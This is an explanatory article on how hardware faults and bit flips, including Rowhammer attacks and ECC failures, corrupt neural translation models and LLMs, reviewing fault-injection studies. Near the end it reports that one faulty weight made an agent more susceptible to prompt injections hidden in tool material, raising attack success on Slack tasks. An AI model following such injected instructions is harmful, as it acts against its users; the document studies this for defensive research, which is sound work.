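# Hardware faults in neural machine translation and other deep-learning inference

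## How a translation model's numbers are stored and how hardware faults change them

Neural machine translation uses a neural network, a type of computer program, to translate text. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stored in memory as patterns of 0s and 1s. To translate a sentence, a chip multiplies the weights by other numbers that represent the sentence. A hardware fault is a physical disturbance or defect that makes a chip store or compute a wrong value. The result is often a bit flip, in which a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. The program can keep running with a wrong weight because the chip can still do the arithmetic, and the translation may be unchanged, slightly worse, gibberish, or fluent but wrong.

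Which of these happens depends a good deal on where the damaged number is in the model and what format the computer stores it in.

### From a German sentence to an English one

Most recent translation models are Transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design and tested it mainly on translation. The sizes given here are those of the paper's base model for English and German.

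To translate the German sentence "Es ist die beste Zeit" into "It is the best of times", the software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 37,000 entries. It then looks up each token's row of 512 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. It adds a pattern of sines and cosines that depends on the token's position, because nothing else in the design encodes word order. From this point on, the sentence is represented by one vector of 512 numbers per token.

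The encoder, a series of six identical layers, reworks these vectors so that each one reflects its context. Every layer begins with attention. The program multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by taking dot products, divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, and applies softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive fractions adding up to 1. Those fractions fix how much of each token's value goes into the new vector:

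Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices that stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d_k is the length of a key. The base model runs eight of these calculations in parallel, each on vectors of 64 numbers, then joins the results and multiplies them by a fourth weight matrix, the output weights. The effect of a fault depends on which of the four weight matrices it hits, because the query and key weights affect only the proportions of the mixture, while the value and output weights determine its contents.

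A feed-forward step follows attention. One matrix widens each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the program sets the negative ones to zero, and a second matrix narrows the vector to 512 again. After each of the two steps, the layer adds the step's input to its output and normalises the sum, rescaling the 512 numbers to a standard average and spread. Normalisation returns an oversized vector to ordinary size but does not undo the damage. If one entry is a million times larger than the others, the other 511 come out almost equal, and the information they held about the token is lost.

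The decoder produces the English sentence one token at a time. Each of its six layers has the same two steps, with a second attention step between them. In this added step, the queries come from the English side and the keys and values come from the encoder's output, which carries the information about the German sentence. The program then multiplies the last vector by the embedding matrix, which this model also uses to embed its input tokens, to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest scheme, the program takes the most probable token, say "It", feeds it back in as input, computes "is", and continues until it produces an end marker. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for every later token.

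The matrix dimensions give a total of about 63 million weights, nearly 19 million of them in the embedding matrix. At 32 bits each, the weights take up about two billion bits, any of which a fault could hit. Translation models in the fault literature are about this size or somewhat larger. In *Seeds of SEED*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues attacked versions of Google's T5 with 77 million and 248 million parameters, as well as OPUS-MT, a family of translation models from academia.

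Large language models, which can also translate, usually have a decoder but no encoder. A single stack of layers processes the instruction, the German sentence and the English written so far as one sequence. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes the two phases of a run. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first output token. In the decode phase, it produces the remaining tokens one by one. Each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier ones, so the program stores them in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache holds a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer, so it grows with the text. Translation models with an encoder commonly use a KV cache for their decoders too.

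### Where the faults come from

*A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues, 2023) lists manufacturing variations and defects among the causes of hardware faults, including latent defects that pass factory tests and cause faults only in use. Chips also age, for example when the insulating layers in their transistors break down, and heat, humidity and vibration add to the strain. An ionising particle that passes through a chip deposits charge, and enough charge in a sensitive part of the circuit changes a stored bit or a signal in transit.

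Attackers can also cause faults. The best-known technique is Rowhammer, which exploits how ordinary main memory (DRAM) works. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. When a program repeatedly activates the same row, cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster and some of their bits flip, even though the program never wrote to them and may not have permission to. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who rents a virtual machine on the same physical server as the victim's neural network. The two customers share memory chips, and the attack requires only unprivileged software that accesses memory in a particular pattern.

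An attacker with access to the device can also cause faults with voltage glitches, laser pulses or electromagnetic interference, according to *DeepNcode* (2024), a proposal for protecting networks against bit flips. Cryptographers have studied such attacks since 1997, because a well-placed error in a cipher can expose its key. *DeepNcode* dates the first work applying them to neural networks to 2017.

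Engineers sort faults by how long the cause lasts. A permanent fault is irreversible damage, usually modeled as a stuck-at fault, in which one wire or cell always holds 0, or always 1, whatever the circuit tries to put there. A transient fault, also called a soft error, corrupts a value but leaves the device intact, and is usually modeled as a bit flip. "Transient" refers only to the disturbance. A particle strike on a memory cell is over almost at once, but the flipped bit stays until something writes to the cell again.

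For a neural network, the kind of value a fault hits therefore matters at least as much. A memory fault is a bit flip in a stored value such as a weight. A translation service loads its weights once and uses them for every sentence, so one flipped weight can affect all its translations until somebody reloads the model. A computation fault is a bit flip in an intermediate result, or activation, and directly affects only one calculation, but later steps can inherit the error. If the fault changes the chosen token, the model builds on that token. If it alters a key or a value during prefill, the wrong number goes into the KV cache, and the model uses it in every later step for the same text. A flip in the cache itself similarly affects later steps until the program discards the cache.

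A permanent defect in an arithmetic circuit recurs whenever a calculation passes through that circuit. Many accelerators for neural networks are systolic arrays, grids of small units that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and pass their inputs to a neighbour. Each unit performs many of the network's calculations, so one short circuit can corrupt many values. Pappalardo and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults of this kind in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In their grid the weights travel from top to bottom, and faults near the top caused serious errors more often because every unit further down the column also received the damaged weight.

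Researchers usually cause faults on purpose to study their effects, rather than wait for them to occur. This is called fault injection. Some injected faults are random, with a program picking the position by chance to imitate radiation or wear. Others are targeted at a position chosen for its effect on the output, as an attacker would choose it. Pappalardo and colleagues distinguish three ways of injecting faults. Exposing real hardware to radiation or a laser produces realistic faults, but it is expensive and gives poor control over where they land. Simulating the circuit in detail gives control but is slow. They estimate that testing 1,000 faults on 10,000 images at one second per run would take about 115 days. Changing a value directly in the running software is cheap and exact, but the results can be unrealistic because this method is the furthest from the hardware.

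### One half in four formats

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which are scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent (the power of two to multiply by), and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, give the digits. To allow negative exponents, the format adds a fixed amount to the exponent before storing it, which is 15 in the 16-bit format float16 and 127 in the 32-bit format float32. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, is float32 with the last 16 bits of the mantissa cut off, so it covers the same range with fewer digits.

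The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹. In float16, its stored exponent is −1 + 15 = 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. In float32 and bfloat16, the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110. The same flip changes it to 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Some models, called quantised models, store each weight as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127, together with a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 1/128, the integer 64 stands for 0.5. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single bit flip changes the value most when it hits the sign bit, which turns 64 into −64.

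| Format | Bits for sign, exponent, mantissa | 0.5 after a flip of the lowest bit | 0.5 after a flip of the sign bit | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 1, 5, 10 | 0.50049 | −0.5 | 32,768 |
| bfloat16 | 1, 8, 7 | 0.50391 | −0.5 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| float32 | 1, 8, 23 | 0.50000006 | −0.5 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | no exponent | 0.50781 | −0.5 | no such bit |

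Flipping the lowest bit is harmless by comparison in every row, and in float32 it changes a weight far less than the rounding from quantisation does. Hong and colleagues show the same contrast with the float32 value 0.15625. Flipping one bit within the mantissa changes it by less than 0.00001, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵.

Like 0.5, every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit in all three floating-point formats. If the number is below 1 in size, flipping that bit multiplies it by 65,536 in float16 and by 2¹²⁸ in the other two, except for the very smallest numbers. If the number is from 1 up to 2 in size, the flip sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern the formats reserve for special cases. Exactly 1 becomes infinity, and anything between 1 and 2 becomes "not a number", the marker for an undefined result. Any sum that includes "not a number"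 also becomes "not a number".

This matters because trained weights are mostly small. Cai and colleagues plotted the weights of two OPUS-MT models and found nearly all of them between −2 and 2, so a single bit flip could make nearly any of them enormous. They also say that a weight in this range stays in it whichever bit flips, which is true only if the top exponent bit is left out, as it is in their attack. For example, no other single flip takes 0.5 above 1.

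The T5 models differed in having some weights in the hundreds. In numbers above 2, the top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the number to almost nothing. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit is more dangerous for these numbers. In float32, it turns 3 into about 5.5 × 10¹⁹.

If a fault changes a float16 weight from 0.5 to 32,768 and the weight is then multiplied by an activation of 0.2, the product is about 6,554. This is added to other terms that are perhaps of the order of 1. At first the error affects one entry in each token's vector, but the next matrix multiplication spreads it to all the others. With an activation of 3, the product would be 98,304, which exceeds float16's largest finite number, 65,504, so the result would become infinity unless the chip does its sums in a wider format.

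With a scale of 1/128, an 8-bit weight always represents a number between −1 and just under 1, and a single bit flip changes it by at most 1. Huang and colleagues also found in fault-injection experiments that quantised integers recover best. However, the shared scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in it changes every weight that depends on it.

### What error-correcting memory does

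Servers commonly use memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. Usually, each 64-bit word, which can hold four float16 weights, is stored with eight extra bits. The code uses only some of the possible 72-bit patterns, chosen so that any two differ in at least four bits.

If one bit flips, the damaged pattern differs by one bit from only one permitted pattern, so the memory controller restores that pattern and the program receives the right weight. After two flips, the pattern differs from every permitted pattern by at least two bits, and several may be equally close, so the controller can detect the error but cannot correct it. According to *ECCploit*, from the VUSec systems security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the program then crashes. Three flips in certain positions leave the pattern one bit away from a different permitted pattern.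 The controller changes it to that pattern, and the program receives a wrong weight.

Rowhammer attacks have succeeded against real memory protected by ECC. ECC had long seemed a sufficient defense because an attacker would need to flip three bits in one word without first flipping only two, which would crash the machine. But two flips don't always cause a crash. *ECC.fail*, a study of Intel servers, found that the code on two processor generations often "corrects" two flips into a wrong value.

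Even when the code works as intended, it covers only data in protected memory. If a flip inside a multiplier produces a wrong product and the chip stores that product in protected memory, the code preserves the error. Huang and colleagues note that some GPUs, and some on-chip storage, lack full ECC. The controller checks a word when it is read, so two separate single flips can accumulate in a word between reads. Servers reduce this risk by scrubbing, a periodic pass through memory that reads each word and writes back the corrected version.

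### Silent corruption and how to score it

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the system returns without crashing or reporting an error. The term covers both trivial and grave errors, so Pappalardo and colleagues grade the outcomes for neural networks more finely. A fault is masked if the output is the same as it would have been without the fault, benign if the output differs but the user can still accept it, and malignant if the user cannot. In their example, a system draws boxes around pedestrians for a self-driving car. A fault that shifts the boxes slightly is benign, and one that leaves a pedestrian without a box is malignant. The distinction is less clear in translation, where replacing the expected word with a synonym is benign and dropping a "not" is malignant, though each changes only one word.

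Researchers who test thousands of translations need a score that a program can compute, and the usual one is BLEU. It runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the word sequences of a machine translation overlap with those of a reference translation by a human. The program counts what share of the single words in the output also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. With p₁ to p₄ for the four shares:

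BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The factor B is below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise, so a translator cannot score well by writing only the words most likely to be right. If the reference is "It is the best of times" and the output is "It is the best of days", the shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, their product is 1/3, and the score is 76. "These are wonderful times" is a fair translation of the same German sentence but scores 0, because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set to reduce the effect of such cases.

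A BLEU score means little on its own. Vaswani and colleagues reported 28.4 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French, both the best results for a single model at the time, and the fault-free German-English translator that Cai and colleagues tested scored 25.69. A fault study therefore has to compare a damaged model with the same model undamaged, on the same sentences. Even then the score can miss a targeted change, because reversing the meaning of one sentence in a test set of several thousand barely changes it. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), which studies attacks through training data instead of hardware, uses BLEU to measure overall translation quality and counts the attack's successes separately, by checking whether the attacker's phrase appears in the output.

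## What random bit flips do to translations and other generated text

In *Error Resilient Transformers* (2023), Ma, Amarnath and Chatterjee flipped random bits in the weights of Marian, an open-source translation model, and tested it on English-to-French translation. The test sentences came from KDE4, a collection of texts from a desktop software project, on which the undamaged model scored 52.71 BLEU. In the paper's opening example, an error rate of 10⁻⁶ turned a correct translation into a bad one. To measure the average effect, Ma and colleagues ran the whole test set on 100 copies of the model, each with its own random set of weight errors. At an error rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, the average score was 0.98, which means the French output shared almost no word sequences with the human translations.

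### How many flips that is

The damage from an error rate of 10⁻⁶ depends on whether the rate is per bit or per weight. Marian has six encoder and six decoder layers, so a model with 77 million weights, the size of the smaller T5 that Cai and colleagues attacked, can stand in for it. If 10⁻⁶ is the chance that any one bit flips, such a model gets about 2,460 flips, about 77 of them in top exponent bits. If it is the chance that any one weight gets a flipped bit, the model gets 77 flips, only two or three of them in top exponent bits.

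Ma and colleagues define the rate for computation faults as the chance that each output value of a layer is wrong, and they flip one bit in each faulty weight. This suggests that the rate is per weight. In a longer journal version, which Ma, Amarnath and colleagues published in 2026, the average score for the same model and test set falls to 1.07 at a rate of 10⁻⁷. This is the same collapse as in the 2023 paper, but at a rate 32 times lower. Since each weight has 32 bits, the two results are consistent if the 2023 rate is per weight and the 2026 rate is per bit.

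The table gives the expected number of flips in 77 million weights on either reading, with the flips in top exponent bits in brackets.

| Test on Marian's weights | Error rate | Flips if the rate is per weight | Flips if the rate is per bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, example sentence | 10⁻⁶ | 77 (2.4) | 2,460 (77) | badly wrong French |
| 2023, whole test set | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 246 (7.7) | 7,900 (246) | BLEU 0.98 |
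| 2026, example sentence | 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 (0.02) | 25 (0.8) | nonsense |
| 2026, whole test set | 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 (0.2) | 246 (7.7) | BLEU 1.07 |

The 2026 paper's error rate for weights must be per bit. If it were per weight, a damaged copy of the model would have 0.2 flips in the top exponent bit on average, about four copies in five would have none, and the average score could not have come anywhere near 1. The paper is inconsistent, though, and in one place defines the rate as the chance of an error per output value. On the per-bit reading, the bad translation of 2023 came from a model with about 77 wrong weights, and the model collapses completely at about 246 wrong weights, roughly eight of which have a flipped top exponent bit.

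Even the lower count is far higher than normal for a server. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collects typical error rates per bit from earlier hardware studies. Server memory with ECC has rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹. On-chip memory has rates of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ at normal voltage and up to 10⁻⁷ when engineers lower the voltage to save energy, and radiation can raise the rate to 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. The rate in the 2023 example is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per bit, which is in the low-voltage range for on-chip memory. At the rates for server memory, between 1 in 400 and 1 in 40 copies of a translator this size would contain a flipped bit. These rates don't account for how long the memory has been running, so they are only a rough guide.

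### A wrong word or nonsense

In the 2026 version, Ma and colleagues also compare memory faults with computation faults, which they call neuron output errors. They give one example of each. The computation fault made the French translation refer to "messages" where the English had "permissions". The memory fault turned the translation into nonsense. Someone who reads only the French would notice the nonsense but would have little reason to doubt the sentence about messages.

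In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced how faults in weights and in intermediate results spread. A wrong weight damages every token's vector, but a wrong intermediate result belongs to one token. In the case they traced, the wrong result damaged that token's vector in the next layer, and the normalisation step that followed removed most of the error.

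However, the "messages" example makes computation faults look milder than they were in this experiment. Ma and colleagues produced it at an error rate of 10⁻⁵, which lowered Marian's average score in one test from 49.0 to 4.8. Most translations must have been ruined, and the readable mistake was an exception. The rate is very high for computation faults. With the layer sizes of the original Transformer, translating a 20-token sentence involves more than a million output values, so even if the rate is per value, a dozen or more would be wrong in every sentence.

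Hardware faults may also keep a translation model from stopping when it should. Ma and colleagues timed 1,000 test runs with computation faults, and Marian took 318 seconds when the errors went uncorrected and about 180 seconds when their proposed correction method suppressed them. They attribute the difference to the decoder, which is disrupted by taking its own wrong tokens as input. Most likely, the faulty model often missed the end of the sentence and kept generating tokens.

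### One fault at a time

Most studies of language models inject one fault per run, which is a less severe test than dozens of simultaneous flips and closer to what a user might meet. Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) did this early on with five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They injected transient faults into an intermediate form of the program, between the source code and the chip's instructions, and concluded that the models were "quite resilient" overall. The effect varied a good deal with the input, the model's design and the task, for example between translating and filling in a missing word. In the summary *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, the blogger monkemanx (2026) gives an average silent data corruption rate of 0.9% and mentions changes of meaning, especially in translation.

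Sun and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to current models. The largest model in the 2023 study had 223 million parameters, and the tests used only ten inputs per dataset. Agarwal and colleagues looked for corruption by comparing outputs word by word and by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are when represented as vectors. Neither method reliably distinguishes a harmless change of wording from a change of meaning.

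Sun and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, injecting more than 13 million faults. They tested German-to-English translation on sentences from WMT16, a standard test set, using three models with about 7 billion weights each: Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further trained for translation. Each run had one fault, which flipped either one or two bits of an intermediate result or two bits of a weight.

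Performance fell by an average of 2.28% across all tasks and models. It fell by 3.2% on tasks in which the model writes text and by 1.65% on multiple-choice questions, where a fault can shift the options' scores without changing which one comes first. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5 on maths problems under memory faults. Sun and colleagues explain that one wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the final answer, while a translation can get somewhat worse and still be usable.

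One of their translation tests measured how often faults change the text of a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model contains several alternative feed-forward networks ("experts") and a small gate layer that selects which of them process each token. Memory faults in the gate layers changed the selection of experts in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced a translation with at least one different token. The translation therefore changed in about 37% of all runs, but the average BLEU score fell by only 2.1%. Most of the changed translations must have stayed close to the fault-free ones in wording, though perhaps not always in meaning.

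The way the program picks tokens also affects how well it withstands faults. A program that always takes the most probable token cannot undo a bad choice. Beam search keeps several partial translations and returns the most probable complete one, so if a fault inserts an odd token into one of them, the others are still available. ALMA withstood computation faults better with beam search. Keeping two candidates gave the full benefit, and keeping more only took longer.

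#### Garbage and fluent errors

For the maths problems, Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong outputs into distorted ones, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally but contain false information. In one subtly wrong output, a plus sign became a minus sign partway through the working, and the final answer was wrong. Memory faults distorted 13.28% of Qwen2.5's outputs, and computation faults distorted about 1%. Subtly wrong outputs outnumbered distorted ones for both models they examined, except for Qwen2.5 under memory faults.

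That majority probably overstates how often a fault causes a fluent error. Sun and colleagues count every final answer that differs from the correct one, and a model of this size gets some problems wrong without any fault. Subtly wrong answers even followed flips in the lowest bits of a number, which hardly change its value. The accuracy figures also suggest an overstatement. Under memory faults, Qwen2.5 lost 13.09% of its accuracy, and 13.28% of its outputs were garbage, so garbage explains nearly the whole loss unless the faults corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. If a fault flips two random bits of a 16-bit weight, the chance that one of them is the top exponent bit is one in eight, or 12.5%, which would explain the size of the garbage share.

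Sun and colleagues flip two bits because ECC can correct only one, but two flips in a word usually make the program stop. Their results therefore apply to memory without ECC and to errors that ECC misses. Because these tests edit numbers in running software, they also cannot show how often a fault would have crashed the program. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects faults into individual GPU instructions and records detected errors as well as silent ones, so it covers crashes too.

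### How failures change as faults accumulate

Wen and colleagues increased the error rate in steps, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit, and examined the kinds of bad output the models produced. They tested three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion weights, on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. They also tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 8 billion weights on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They ran each setting ten times.

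They sort the corrupted answers into four patterns:

- Token corruption: the output consists of malformed or endlessly repeated tokens.
- Language drift: the grammar is sound, but the text mixes languages, such as English and Chinese.
- Logical corruption: the text is fluent, but its reasoning contradicts itself, goes wrong or runs in circles.
- Premature termination: the model stops before it has finished.

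Wen and colleagues use "hallucination" for all four. The word normally means fluent text that is false or unsupported, so it fits logical corruption much better than a string of broken tokens.

On the maths problems, logical corruption dominated at the lowest error rates. Language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and at high rates nearly everything was token corruption. The code-writing models changed more abruptly, with logical corruption dominating up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and token corruption accounting for all the corrupted outputs beyond that. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strict syntax of code, which a small disruption can break.

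A rate of 10⁻⁹ is a hundred times lower than the one at which Marian collapsed, but the code-writing models have many more weights. At that rate, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would have about 110 flips, about seven of them in top exponent bits. Marian collapsed with about eight flips in those bits. The comparison is loose because the code-writing models vary in size and a BLEU score is not a count of broken outputs. Still, the number of top-exponent flips seems to predict the damage better than the error rate does.

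The results at the lowest rates are harder to interpret. At 10⁻¹², a model with 7 billion weights has on average about a tenth of a flipped bit, so most trials had no fault. Wrong answers in those trials are the model's ordinary mistakes, which in a maths problem look just like logical corruption. Huang and colleagues similarly concluded from their own experiments that noise dominates the results when a model performs poorly on a task without faults. The claim that a few faults mainly produce fluent errors therefore needs a comparison with fault-free runs sorted in the same way, though this problem does not affect the evidence of collapse at high rates.

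Huang and colleagues also saw language drift when a DeepSeek model switched from English to Chinese after a fault. They note that these are the two main languages in its training data. Such drift would be obvious in a translation, but premature termination might not be. An English translation that drops the last clause of a German sentence can still be a complete sentence, and only someone who compares it with the original would notice the omission.

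### When the output triggers an action

A person can discard a garbled translation, but when a program acts on generated text, nobody may look at it first. This can happen with agents, in which a language model chooses an action, such as sending a message or changing a setting, and receives the result before choosing the next one. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared more than 2,400 agent runs without faults with more than 4,300 in which they had flipped two random bits in one random weight and left the error in place for the whole run. The 218 tasks came from HomeBench, which tests commands for smart homes; AgentDojo, which tests the use of software tools; and Agentic Misalignment, which places the model in situations where it could choose to do harm.

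The most visible failure was a token storm, Rubey and colleagues' term for when the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. The other common failure was a malformed tool call, an instruction that the software cannot carry out. The table shows their results for AgentDojo, the only one of the three collections in which an agent takes several turns and so has a chance to correct itself.

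| Model | Token storms | Malformed tool calls | Recovery after a malformed call | Tasks completed, without and with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 56.0%, 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% | 51.0%, 57.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 32.0%, 28.4% |

No agent recovered from a token storm, because the output contained no action and the test software ended the run. After a malformed tool call, an agent sometimes noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, or checked the call against the tool's specification and corrected it. In a single-turn test, these malformed calls would have counted as final failures.

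The 61.4% figure for Qwen3.8 warrants caution because the model may well produce many of those malformed calls even without faults. It completed more tasks with faults than without them, which would be strange if faults had caused most of the malformed calls. Rubey and colleagues want more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from the normal variation between runs.

The effect on output length is clearer. On HomeBench, faults lowered Qwen3.6's share of exactly correct answers from 75.6% to 71.4%, but increased its average output from 1,656 tokens to 2,505. Across all three collections, faults made the output 38% longer on average, and runs with token storms produced 96% of the additional tokens. A typical run with a fault was only a little longer than one without, but a few continued to the limit, much as Marian seems to have done. Operators could catch these cases by monitoring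 output length.

Checking output length would not reveal a well-formed but wrong action. In examples printed by Rubey and colleagues, one agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without justification, and a third reported a problem to the wrong recipient. They say that only a few faults had effects like these, but they did not measure how many. These errors are the hardest to notice, and there is no reliable estimate of their frequency, which is also true of the hardest errors to notice in translation.

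Faults can also affect whether an agent behaves safely. AgentDojo includes prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material that the agent reads. On average, random faults barely changed how often these attacks succeeded, but the effect varied widely between faults. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had caused an attack on Qwen3.6 to succeed and ran the damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. The attacks succeeded in 43% of cases, up from 31% without the fault, and in tasks involving the messaging service Slack the rate rose from 57% to 92%. They had picked this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows what a single wrong weight can do but not how often this happens. The damaged model still completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 56% without the fault, so a check of its ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem.

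## Where in a language model a random fault does most damage

A random bit flip usually has no noticeable effect on a language model's output, but occasionally ruins it. The effect depends largely on where and when the flip occurs. To study this, Huang and colleagues built LLMFI, a program that flips a bit in a running language model and lets the experimenter separately choose the part of the model, the stage of the run and the position of the bit.

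The main experiments used three models in float16: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, a DeepSeek model with about 7 billion, and a Google Gemma model with about 8.5 billion. The 13 tasks were seven sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions, two multilingual sets of the same kind, two sets of maths problems and two of programming problems. Each trial flipped one bit at a random place inside one of the model's Transformer layers, also called blocks, and every input went through ten trials. The program always chose the most probable token, so without a fault the same input always gave the same output.

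Averaged over the three models, the largest loss on questions with fixed options was 4.25 percentage points, from computation faults on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The largest loss on generated text was 5.01 points, from memory faults on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The HumanEval loss is also proportionally larger, because the models solved only 42% of the problems without faults and lost about an eighth of those correct solutions with them.

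None of the 13 tasks was translation, and the two multilingual sets are a poor substitute. MMMLU consists of exam questions with four options, and the models averaged 44% on it, against 25% for guessing. On XCOPA, which has two options and includes languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, they averaged 56%, against 50% for guessing. Computation faults lowered accuracy by 4.25 points on BoolQ and only 0.49 on MMMLU, but faults have less accuracy to reduce when a model is often guessing. The four generative tasks are closer to translation because they also require the model to write text token by token.

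### The first token and the ones after it

LLMFI splits the prefill phase in two. It first processes the whole prompt and keeps only the KV cache, the stored record of the prompt. Then it processes the last token of the prompt again, using the cache, to produce the first output token. Ordinary software does both in one pass. Splitting them separates faults that damage the cache from faults that affect the calculation of the first output token. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on the two tasks with the largest losses.

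| Stage at which the fault occurs | BoolQ, computation fault | BoolQ, memory fault | HumanEval, computation fault | HumanEval, memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.71 | 83.71 | 42.43 | 42.43 |
| Prefill | 82.81 | 82.05 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
| First token | 79.47 | 83.12 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| A random later step | 83.71 | 83.71 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

On BoolQ, the model's first token is its answer. A computation fault during that step directly affects the vector that determines whether the answer is yes or no, and no later step can correct a resulting error. A fault after the first token doesn't affect the result because the model has already answered. The first token's vulnerability is therefore partly due to the test's format.

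Faults of both kinds also did the most damage at the first token in all four generative tasks. The first token shapes the rest of the text, since the model takes it as input for everything that follows. The comparison with later steps is uneven, though, because Huang and colleagues let the models write up to 512 tokens on HumanEval, and they note that faults at random later steps may come too late to affect a short answer.

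Memory faults at the first token barely affected results on BoolQ. Huang and colleagues explain that a wrong weight takes time to have an effect, and at this stage the model processes only one token. The size of the error may be a second reason. An intermediate result is a sum of thousands of products, each of a weight and an activation. A flip in the top exponent bit of the result can magnify the whole sum, whereas the same flip in a weight magnifies only one of the products. A wrong weight can do more harm during prefill, because it acts on every token of the prompt, while a computation fault directly affects only one.

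How long a fault persists matters more for longer texts. A computation fault that doesn't change the chosen token has little further effect, but a wrong weight affects the computation of every later token. Memory faults therefore did more damage than computation faults at every stage on HumanEval.

Huang and colleagues also injected faults into Phi at fixed steps from the 2nd to the 64th. The model recovered less often from early faults than from late ones. For one maths problem, they injected 100 faults at every fourth step. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at most steps and fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect that the model's output at those two steps included something that later steps depended on, such as a number for the calculation.

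When Sun and colleagues injected computation faults only while a model was writing out its reasoning, the final answers hardly changed, because the model could recover from a wrong token. Translation benefits less from this recovery because every token is part of the result. A wrong word stays in the sentence even if the model continues correctly after it.

### The last blocks and the down-projection

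Huang and colleagues injected computation faults into one block at a time, at the first token, and kept the other settings fixed. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi scored between 81.26 and 82.21 when the fault was in one of its first 29 blocks, and between 80.16 and 80.39 when it was in one of the last three. The other two models also did worse when the fault was in one of the last three or four blocks.

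An error near the end of the model does more damage because fewer blocks remain that can dilute it before the program chooses a token. Each block adds its own contribution to the vector and normalises it, and the functions between the matrices can suppress some wrong values.

The effect is fairly small, however. Phi scored 85.20 without faults. Even a fault in an early block lowered its score by three or four points, and a fault in one of the last three blocks lowered it by about five.

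Differences between the parts of a single block were larger. In the feed-forward step of Phi, the first matrix widens each vector from 3,072 numbers to 16,384, and a second, the down-projection, brings it back to 3,072. When Huang and colleagues damaged the down-projection's output in the last block, accuracy on BoolQ fell to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for the DeepSeek model and 74.58% for Gemma, a loss of 7 to 10 points. Faults after the widening matrix did the least harm. Faults at the normalisation step and the query, key and value matrices were in between.

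Huang and colleagues conclude that widening a vector spreads an error over many numbers and narrowing it concentrates the error, so they propose checksums for the matrices that do not widen the vector. But they ran this comparison in the model's last block, and the down-projection, which narrows the vector, is the last matrix in that block. Only a final normalisation and the output layer come after it. Its position may therefore explain the result as well as its shape does, and only a test in a middle block could separate the two explanations.

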